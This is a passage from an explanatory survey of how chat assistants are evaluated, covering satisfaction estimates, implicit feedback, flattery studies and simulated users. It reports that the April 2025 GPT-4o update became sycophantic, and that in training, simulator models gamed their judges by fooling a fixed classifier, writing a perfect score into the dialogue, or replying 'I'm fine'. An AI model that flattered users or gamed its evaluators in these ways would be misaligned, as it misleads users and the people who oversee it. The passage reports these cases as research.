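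To check the judge, the researchers had 19 outside experts rate sampled conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). But this figure appears to rest on only 36 conversations, because several experts rated the same conversations on just four criteria, with nine conversations for each. On those criteria, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, and a judge can hardly be more reliable than that where the experts themselves differ.

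The experts also reviewed the test conversations. In 33 assessments, they found the conversations an adequate test of the criterion 20 times, were unsure ten times and found them inadequate three times. On seven criteria about interfering with a user's planning, no model passed a single conversation. This looks suspicious, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the rubric and the judge before attributing the failures to the models.

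They describe the scenarios as stress tests, so a failure rate of 47% doesn't mean that a chatbot behaves badly in 47% of ordinary conversations. Their reviewers rated the pressure from the simulated user as significant or extreme in 71% of a sample. The models also ran without the memory, safeguards and other parts of a finished product. And six exchanges are too few for even a real user to become dependent on a chatbot.

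## Estimating satisfaction from feedback and behaviour

Message counts and return visits are easy to record, but they don't directly measure whether users were satisfied. Asking users after every chat would interrupt them, and many would ignore the question, so developers usually estimate satisfaction from other evidence.

### Satisfaction as success minus cost

An early method dates from when people phoned automated systems for train information. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed surveying users once, finding which measurable features of a conversation predict their answers, and then using those features to estimate satisfaction without further surveys.

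One feature is task success. The evaluator lists the facts that the caller and the program have to exchange, such as the departure city and the time of day, and checks the values at the end of each conversation against the correct ones. Cohen's kappa measures the match, with the conversations as one rater and the answer key as the other. The remaining features are costs, such as the total number of utterances or the number that went into repairing misunderstandings. The formula is

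performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs and N converts each feature into standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds, utterances and kappas become comparable. Linear regression then finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the satisfaction that users reported in the survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for 16 callers and two programs. Program A confirms each detail with a separate yes-or-no question, and Program B includes the confirmation in its next question.

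| | Average kappa | Average repair utterances | Average satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.83 | 27 | 2.0 |
| Program B | 0.66 | 10 | 3.5 |

The regression gives kappa a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It drops the total number of utterances, which adds almost nothing because it is closely correlated with the number of repairs. Program A is 0.24 standard deviations above the average on kappa and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Program B scores +0.44. It makes more uncorrected mistakes, but its callers spend much less effort on corrections and are happier.

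In the dinner conversation, the almond cake would count as a dialogue cost because the host corrected it, while the outdated budget of 60 euros would lower task success because nobody corrected it.

Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to a different program or task without testing them there. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a model fitted to one system's data predicted satisfaction much better for some systems than for others, and that it couldn't distinguish between groups of users. PARADISE also needs a list of correct values for every task, which is available for train timetable queries but not for general chat.

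### Clicks, complaints and silence

Chat assistants usually collect explicit feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Implicit feedback is any user behaviour that may reveal an opinion nobody asked for. Each signal can be interpreted in at least one way besides the obvious one.

| What the user does | Obvious reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the assistant | The answer helped | The user is polite |
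| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | The user wants a second version |
| Corrects a mistake | The answer was wrong | The user still trusts the assistant to fix it |
| Copies the answer | The user will use it | The user wants to check it somewhere else |
| Leaves | The job is done | The user has given up |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are easier to interpret than behaviour, but the people who click aren't a random sample. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 4% of them click thumbs up and 1% of the other 300 click thumbs down, the developer receives 28 positive votes and 3 negative ones, which gives an approval rate of about 90% when only 70% of users are satisfied. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) analysed a week of data from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat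 assistant. They found that users gave positive feedback more through the buttons and negative feedback more through what they wrote.

A user leaving the conversation is the hardest signal to interpret. The dinner host wrote nothing after the shopping list, and the transcript would be the same whether the host had gone shopping or given up on the menu.

A user's silence is informative only if satisfied and dissatisfied users leave without comment at different rates. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's users are satisfied, and that 80% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied users leave without comment. Of every 100 conversations, 56 then end with a silent satisfied user and 18 with a silent dissatisfied user. The probability that a silent user is satisfied is therefore 56/74, or 76%, which is only slightly higher than the 70% for all users. Developers can learn the rates of silence only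 by asking some of the silent users whether they were satisfied.

Some evaluators do not count a user's silence as feedback. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which concerns coding assistants, defines eight kinds of user reaction, including frustration, a request to undo the work and a request to save it to the project. All eight apply only if the user writes something after the assistant has finished.

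Even when the user does write, the same conversation can fit two labels. *BoRP* (2026) rates users' acceptance from 1 for total rejection to 5 for explicit praise. A user who carries on with further tasks gets a 4, and one who runs into explicit obstacles gets a 2. The dinner host ran into explicit obstacles and also carried on with further tasks, so that conversation could be rated 2 or 4.

### Deriving a rubric from thumbs

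Lin and colleagues designed SPUR to estimate user satisfaction and explain the reasons for it. GPT-4 writes the method's rubric in three steps.

1. *Extraction.* GPT-4 reads a conversation that ended with a thumbs up and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. It may use only what is in the text, and it may answer that it found none. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs down.
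2. *Summarisation.* The lists are too long for one prompt, so GPT-4 takes 100 reasons at a time and condenses them into a rubric of ten items. That rubric goes into the next batch along with 100 new reasons, and the rubric from the last batch is the final one. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction each get their own.
3. *Scoring.* For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 items applies. If one does, it scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the item is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction, and otherwise the item gets 0. The estimate is the sum of the satisfaction scores minus the sum of the dissatisfaction scores, so it lies between −100 and 100.

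The Copilot rubric counts polite correction as satisfaction and an angry or disappointed tone as dissatisfaction. Suppose the dinner host politely points out the allergy and the assistant apologises. With invented scores, the conversation might get 5 for the correction, 4 for the absence of frustration and 4 for requesting specific tasks, a total of 13. If the host responds angrily to the same mistake, the conversation keeps the 4 for the tasks but loses 7 for the tone, a total of −3. The assistant's outdated budget affects the score only if the host complains, because the prompt tells GPT-4 to judge the user's messages and use the replies only as context.

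Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and on three public sets of task-oriented dialogues in which other researchers had labelled users' satisfaction. The scores are F1, which here combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the method finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
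|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain instruction | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two example conversations | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Regression on text embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |

SPUR came first on all four datasets, using only about 400 labelled conversations for Copilot. Its lead was substantial on ReDial, but on SGD a plain instruction did nearly as well. The two examples made GPT-4 worse, apparently because it relied too much on those particular conversations. A reward model, which developers use in training to predict which reply people will prefer, reached only 52.7 on Copilot.

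Rubrics also work less well on kinds of conversation they weren't made for. On the three public sets, a rubric made from the set's own data scored 9% to 21% higher than the Copilot rubric. For MWOZ, which consists of bookings, 14 of the 20 items were not in the Copilot rubric. One of these new items treats a change of mind without a clear reason as a sign of dissatisfaction, so the dinner assistant could get a lower score because the host raised the budget.

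The Copilot test uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as the correct labels, so it leaves out everyone who didn't vote. The F1 of 75 therefore measures how well GPT-4 can predict the vote of someone who voted. SPUR did much worse in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), where some conversations had a third label, neutral. SPUR was designed for two labels, so the paper counted any score near zero as neutral.

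Because running GPT-4 on billions of conversations would cost too much, Lin and colleagues had it label a sample for two of the items, gratitude and negative feedback, and trained small classifiers to imitate its labels. They used these classifiers to compare clicks with written feedback.

### Implicit feedback in real logs

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of chats: LMSYS-chat-1M, from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their conversations. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information.

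People can recognise these signals fairly well. Two of the researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.74 on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact kind of feedback. More than half of user messages later in a conversation contained feedback, which was mostly negative and rarely praise. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

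Automatic detection was much less reliable. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A stronger model would presumably do better, but Liu, Zhang and Choi used this detector for their larger analyses, so the figures that follow are rough.

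Praise was a poor sign of a good reply. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from people who tried to get the model to break its own rules and thanked it when it complied.

Training on these signals had mixed results. When the researchers trained Vicuna 7B, a small open model, to favour replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints, its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its score on WildBench, a harder test, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. The same training raised Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score from 3.09 to 3.88. The researchers also trained the small models on replies rewritten by GPT-4o-mini. This helped a lot, but on WildBench, rewriting replies that had drawn complaints helped no more than rewriting randomly chosen ones, so the complaints didn't identify the replies most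 worth fixing.

The choice of signal also affects how often a model sends controversial messages. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used signals from users' behaviour to choose between candidate replies. Selecting replies likely to get any answer at all produced the largest share of controversial messages, possibly because provocation gets people to write once more. Selecting for long and joyful answers from users cut that share from 17% to 8.5%, and human annotators still preferred the results to the baseline. Chai's continuation signal also measures whether the user answers at all.

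### Satisfied with wrong answers

A caller booked on a train from the wrong city soon notices the mistake, but the answers to many questions people now ask chat assistants are harder to check. *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the SIGDIAL conference on dialogue research, compared user satisfaction against answer accuracy in one such case.

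The researchers recruited 49 programmers to work with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on iTrust, a health-records program that researchers use as a test bed. The task was to judge whether the code met requirements from HIPAA, the US health privacy law, such as protecting the integrity of patients' records. A programmer can't check this by running the code. Copilot had to choose one of four verdicts, from satisfied to denied, explain it, and name the relevant lines of code. The participants rated their agreement with each part out of 4, and two experts had worked out the correct answers in advance. After the researchers removed low-quality responses, 34 conversations remained, averaging 12 turns (a prompt and its reply count as one turn).

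| Part of the answer | Participants' agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | 0.38 |
| Explanation | 3.31 | 0.52 |
| Location in the code | 3.34 | 0.20 |

Participants agreed with 91% to 94% of the answers. In one case, a participant strongly agreed with Copilot's answer even though the requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords and Copilot pointed to the code for resetting them.

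The two columns use different scales. The score for explanations is a BERTScore, so 0.52 doesn't mean that about half the explanations were right. The gap for verdicts and locations is still far too wide for the difference in scale to explain. Participants also agreed most with the locations, where Copilot was least accurate.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then applied the PARADISE method to 32 of the conversations. They began with 21 features and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained:

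N(satisfaction) = −0.583 × N(words per reply) − 0.485 × N(turns that supply information) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns)

Replies averaged 129 words, with a standard deviation of 105. This equation predicts that an assistant averaging 234 words per reply would score 0.583 standard deviations lower on satisfaction than one averaging 129, or about 2 points lower on a survey where scores ranged from 20 to 37. The resulting advice is to be brief, take the initiative and avoid giving people too much information.

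The advice about brevity seems the safest of the three. The number of turns that supply information correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so the researchers had removed the total. The second term may therefore only show that people disliked long conversations. Proactive turns were rare, and one conversation contained 12 of the 36. With so many candidate features for 32 conversations, some could also have been selected by chance.

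Task success was the last feature to be dropped. Its p-value was 0.134, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the study didn't detect an effect of accuracy on satisfaction, but the study was too small to rule one out. The paper warns developers against training an assistant to maximise this equation, because doing so would probably make wrong answers more convincing rather than less frequent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

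OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' approval. After an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the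 main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but an invented example shows how such a shift can work. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs have a weight of 0.4, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 1.00 to 0.96. If the weight of the thumbs rises to 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.10, even though the thumbs still count for less than the main signal.

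OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the new model's sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B test than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

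By Sunday 27 April, after watching how people used the model for two days, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, reproduced in the company forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

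OpenAI promised to let problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, block a release even when A/B tests look good or the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and describe known limitations when it announces an update. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

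### Do people prefer flattery?

Several changes happened at once in the GPT-4o case, so it can't show how much of the users' approval was due to the flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model. They were randomly assigned either a version designed to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do or a less accommodating one.

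People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, quality ratings were 9% higher both in this experiment and in one where participants read a single reply to an imagined dilemma. Live chats with the flattering version also left participants 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

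A gain of 9% is modest but enough to mislead a developer who chooses between two models by their average rating. Each participant saw only one version, so none could compare it with a blunter answer. Willingness to return is a stated intention, like the intent to quit in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. All the conversations were about personal conflicts, where people have an obvious interest in hearing that they were right, whereas someone who wants a nut-free dessert has no interest in hearing that almond cake is fine.

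In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, giving some participants a warm reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Just making a sycophantic model sound less friendly would therefore probably not remove these effects.

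## Simulated users

Clicks, surveys and usage logs come from people who have already used an assistant. A developer who wants to compare ten versions before releasing any of them needs another source of conversations, preferably with users who want the same things each time. A fixed script of user messages is easy to run and repeat, but it can't respond to what the assistant says, such as a question about how many guests are coming. Evaluators therefore often have a second language model play the user.

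### How a language model plays the user

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe each message from a simulated user as a random draw from a language model:

uₜ ~ P(u | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

*I* is what the user knows and wants, *S* is the user's style of writing, and *H* is the conversation so far. For the dinner host, *I* might contain the six guests, the allergy, the vegetarian main course and the plan to raise the budget, and *S* might specify short messages without greetings. The assistant receives only *H*, so it must ask for the rest or wait for the user to mention it.

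In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a user simulator with no goal can't be steered towards a task, while one given every detail of the goal mostly repeats its instructions. They settled on giving the simulator a short summary of what the user is trying to do.

Some prompts include style instructions meant to make the simulator write less like an assistant. The prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a typical user who sometimes makes mistakes and puts in little effort. The one in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has the model copy a persona's vocabulary, message length and punctuation, and adjust its emotions to the latest reply. Writing like a user is hard for chat models because they have learned to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic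 Users, Real Differences*, found that GPT models stayed in character better when the role labels were swapped, so that the simulator's own messages appeared in its input as the assistant's.

The conversation ends when the simulator writes an agreed marker or the conversation reaches a limit. *Mind2Dialogue* tells the simulator to stop when it has met its goal, when its frustration peaks or when it has nothing left to ask. Liu, Yun and colleagues didn't let their simulators stop before the fourth user message and cut them off at the tenth. Some limit is necessary because a chat model playing a user rarely ends the conversation. Naous and colleagues checked whether simulators ended conversations where the real user had, and the chat models they tested got an F1 of at most 15 out of 100.

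A separate judge can then score the finished conversation, or a program can check the result, for example whether the agent booked the right flight. The simulator can also fill in a satisfaction survey as the customer, in which case the same model supplies both the customer's behaviour and opinion.

Simulators work best when they have little to decide. Laban and colleagues' simulated user only chose which prepared piece of the request to reveal next. The one in *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate a phone, only answers the assistant's questions from a written profile. In a manual check, 86 of 89 answers were supported by the profile and limited to what the assistant had asked. In two of the three failures, the assistant asked an unnecessary question and the simulator had to make up an answer.

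### Does a simulated user give the same ratings as a real one?

Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants from 2024. In 450 of them the assistant tutored the participant on a maths problem, and in the other 459 the participant used it to write an email, a blog post or a piece of fiction. Participants chose their own problem or topic, talked for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants on the same tasks, and separately had GPT-4o rate the results.

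With only the task and background in its prompt, GPT-4o made a wordy student. Its messages in the tutoring sessions averaged about 90 words, against 15.5 for real participants. The researchers therefore added a user profile, which GPT-4o extracted from the real conversation. The profile could cover what the student already understood or what tone the writer wanted, along with more than 25 habits such as message length, grammar and how the person gives feedback. Messages in tutoring fell to 23.5 words, and the simulated ratings moved closer to the human ones:

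| Task | Spearman's correlation without a profile | With the best profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |

For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacts. For writing, it helped to include everything.

These correlations are over 27 groups of conversations. Each group is one of nine assistants at one of three difficulty levels, or one assistant with one type of document. Averaging about 17 conversations per group smooths out most of the differences between individuals. A correlation of 0.77 therefore means that simulated users can tell fairly well which assistants do better on which kind of problem, but not that a simulated conversation predicts how a particular person would rate theirs.

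Some of the remaining error comes from the judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its scores correlated with the participants' at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the person with a simulator therefore lowered the correlation by only about 0.06 in tutoring, but by about 0.19 in writing. The profiles may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because they came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator had to reproduce. A participant who complained a lot because the assistant was bad could be profiled as someone who complains a lot, and a new user has no such profile.

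People also disagreed with one another. Of 186 pairs of participants who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% rated their interactions differently, and 41.9% differed by more than one point. Of 34 such pairs in tutoring, 85.3% gave different ratings, and in 35.3% one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

A one-point difference on a ten-point scale is small and partly reflects how generously each person rates, but it makes a single rating weak evidence of the assistant's quality. If ratings of the same assistant on the same topic have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), one rating is typically off by about 1.5 points, whereas an average of 17 is typically off by about 0.4. The differences between raters also limit what can be expected of a simulator, since it has no single correct rating to reproduce.

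Dou and colleagues then used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, including newer ones, and GPT-5 ranked first. But the assistants' interaction ratings for writing barely differed. Seventeen of the 18 scored between 8.82 and 9.10, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.26 points behind GPT-5. The human participants had also given most assistants similar ratings for writing, so the narrow range may be due to the task as much as the simulator. The ratings for the finished documents varied more.

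### Real people in a customer-service test

τ-bench is a test in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. An agent, here a chat assistant that can look up and change records, has to handle the request within company policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a pass or a fail.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. Three different groups each covered the same 165 tasks, and every customer dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The people received the instructions that the simulator normally gets, and filled in a survey afterwards. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

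To compare them, they built the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how often they ask questions or sound unsure, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these averages several simple measurements, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. For a measurement with the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

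100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

When simulating users, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Very short messages, of three words or fewer, made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's. The similarity score for each trait is twice the smaller percentage divided by the sum of the two, times 100, so equal percentages score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for very short messages.

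The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the difference between the two rates at each level, and subtracted the weighted average of these differences from 100. The sixth score compares the simulator's survey answers with people's answers about the same conversations.

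| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

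The first column shows how closely the three groups of people resembled one another, so 92.7 is a realistic upper limit for the simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained specifically to act as a user, did worse than most ordinary chat models.

The transcripts show how simulated users differ from people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in complete sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and thanked the agent for its help. It needed three messages, compared with eight for the person. When an agent retrieved the wrong reservation, the person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach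 in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent's success rate was below 63.6% with the four models built to imitate people. The researchers think these models failed to follow the detailed instructions, which fits their low scores on the index.

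Changing the prompt didn't fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share that sounded unsure rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tried only one such prompt, so a different one might do better.

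A developer who relied on GPT-5.1's survey answers would think customers liked the agent much more than they did. The model rated the agent as more human-like than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall mark was higher by 18%. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people only on whether the task had succeeded.

τ-bench's pass or fail result was also only weakly related to what customers thought of the conversation. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. Cramér's V between the benchmark's results and people's judgments was 0.168, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same whether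 the agent had passed or failed.

This doesn't show that the people were right. A customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong order, much as the programmers in Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues' study agreed with wrong answers. But the benchmark accepts only one final state of the database, and other researchers have found errors in its tasks. Developers need both measures, since one checks the records and the other the customer's satisfaction.

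The study's participants were role-playing, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their first language, which limits its findings. Its scores for reactions are also limited because they count certain words anywhere in the conversation, without checking that the agent had just made a mistake. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. The agent's success rate also changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched agents.

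### Eight ways to differ from a real user

A customer in τ-bench has a detailed script, but most people who open a chat assistant don't. Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations from public collections, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. They summarised what each user had wanted, gave that summary to seven simulators, and let each one talk to GPT-4o-mini. They call the method realsim, and it compares real and simulated conversations along eight dimensions:

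- what the user asks for, and what feedback they give
- the emotions they express, the personal details they reveal and the knowledge they seem to have
- the length, the language and the mistakes in their messages

The comparison is between whole collections of conversations, which can reveal patterns that no single transcript would, such as every simulated user being polite, which is believable in one conversation but not across a thousand.

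| User | Words per conversation | Language errors detected (rate) | Difference from real feedback (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.17 | 0 |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, described as "a human user" | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2, described as "a human user" | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, with a persona invented for the task | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 |

The last column is the total variation distance, the share of feedback labels that would have to change for the two collections to match. The chat models gave far more praise than real users do, so a test based on them shows little about how an assistant handles complaints or a user who gives no feedback. The simulators also made different requests from real users, who mostly wanted information or finished text. In the conversations about job applications, for example, real users asked for a CV, while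 GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one.

Inventing a persona often made simulated users less realistic. When GPT-4o-mini played a specific character, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, it gave many more personal details than real users do, and the difference rose from 49.6 to 77.7. The profiles in SimulatorArena had the opposite effect, probably because they described a real person's habits, whereas an invented character gives the model a backstory to repeat.

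UserLM-8b was the closest to real users overall, but it had an advantage because many of the real conversations came from WildChat, which it was trained on. It still failed to end conversations at the right time, and it did not reproduce differences between topics, such as people expressing more sadness when writing songs than when choosing a brand name.

### Training a model to be the user

Developers usually train language models to predict the assistant's side of a conversation, but Naous and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the user's side. They summarised the user's goal in each of about 344,000 WildChat conversations, then trained the model to predict the user's next message from that goal and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was an end-of-conversation marker, so the model also learned when users leave.

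The resulting model, UserLM-8b, wrote more like a person than GPT-4o did when playing a user. A commercial detector of AI-written text scored its opening messages 80 out of 100 on average for being human, compared with 90 for real users and 3 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8b also stayed in its role more often. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o withheld the answer in only 39% of cases, and UserLM-8b in 94%. More capable assistants weren't reliably better simulators, as GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures.

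GPT-4o scored 57.4% as the assistant on maths and programming tasks when UserLM-8b simulated the user, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a more realistic estimate. Some of the drop could equally come from flaws in the simulator, since UserLM-8b left out more of the required information and often added demands that weren't part of the task. Without results from human users on the same tasks, nobody can tell how much of the 17-point difference is due to realism.

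UserLM-2.0, from Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tries to correct this weakness. The researchers started from a model trained in the same way and added reinforcement learning with a combined reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

The quality score is either 1 or 0, and is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or acts as the assistant. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator has mentioned, and the termination score rewards it for ending the conversation only after mentioning them all. For naturalness, a small classifier predicts whether a real person wrote the simulator's messages, and the simulator earns a point if the classifier predicts that one did.

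Gul and colleagues retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, because against a fixed classifier the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it every time with longer messages and fewer turns, and then made no further useful improvement. When an LLM judge rewarded naturalness, the conversations were easier to recognise as simulated than those from a model with no naturalness reward.

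They count a simulated conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the goal and goes undetected by at least one of three detectors.

| User | Share of the goal conveyed | Fools at least one detector | Valid conversations | Cost of 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
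| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | |

The chat models also included too much in the first message. Real users gave 56% of their requirements there, while the two chat models that Gul and colleagues compared gave 70% to 77%. This difference matters in studies of requests that users spread over several messages.

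UserLM-2.0 still falls well short of real users. Only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when the goal had seven parts, compared with 82% for real people. The test is also lenient, because a conversation has to fool only one detector to pass. A detector trained specifically to spot UserLM-2.0 gave the model's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with about 96% for those of actual users. UserLM-2.0 was trained only on plain chat with one small assistant, so τ-bench-style tasks would be new to it.

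In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OSim-8B, on a broader mixture of 21.4 million interactions, including online discussions, film dialogue and psychology experiments. The model was not trained on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, yet it scored 93.2 for reactions on the User-Sim Index, close to the human score of 93.5. Its overall score on the index was slightly below that of DeepSeek-V3.1. Training with LLM judges also led the model to take shortcuts. In one exercise, it wrote into the dialogue that its relationship score should be perfect. In another, it shortened its replies to "I'm fine", which left no errors for the judge to mark. The researchers had to add a detector and change the rewards to stop this.

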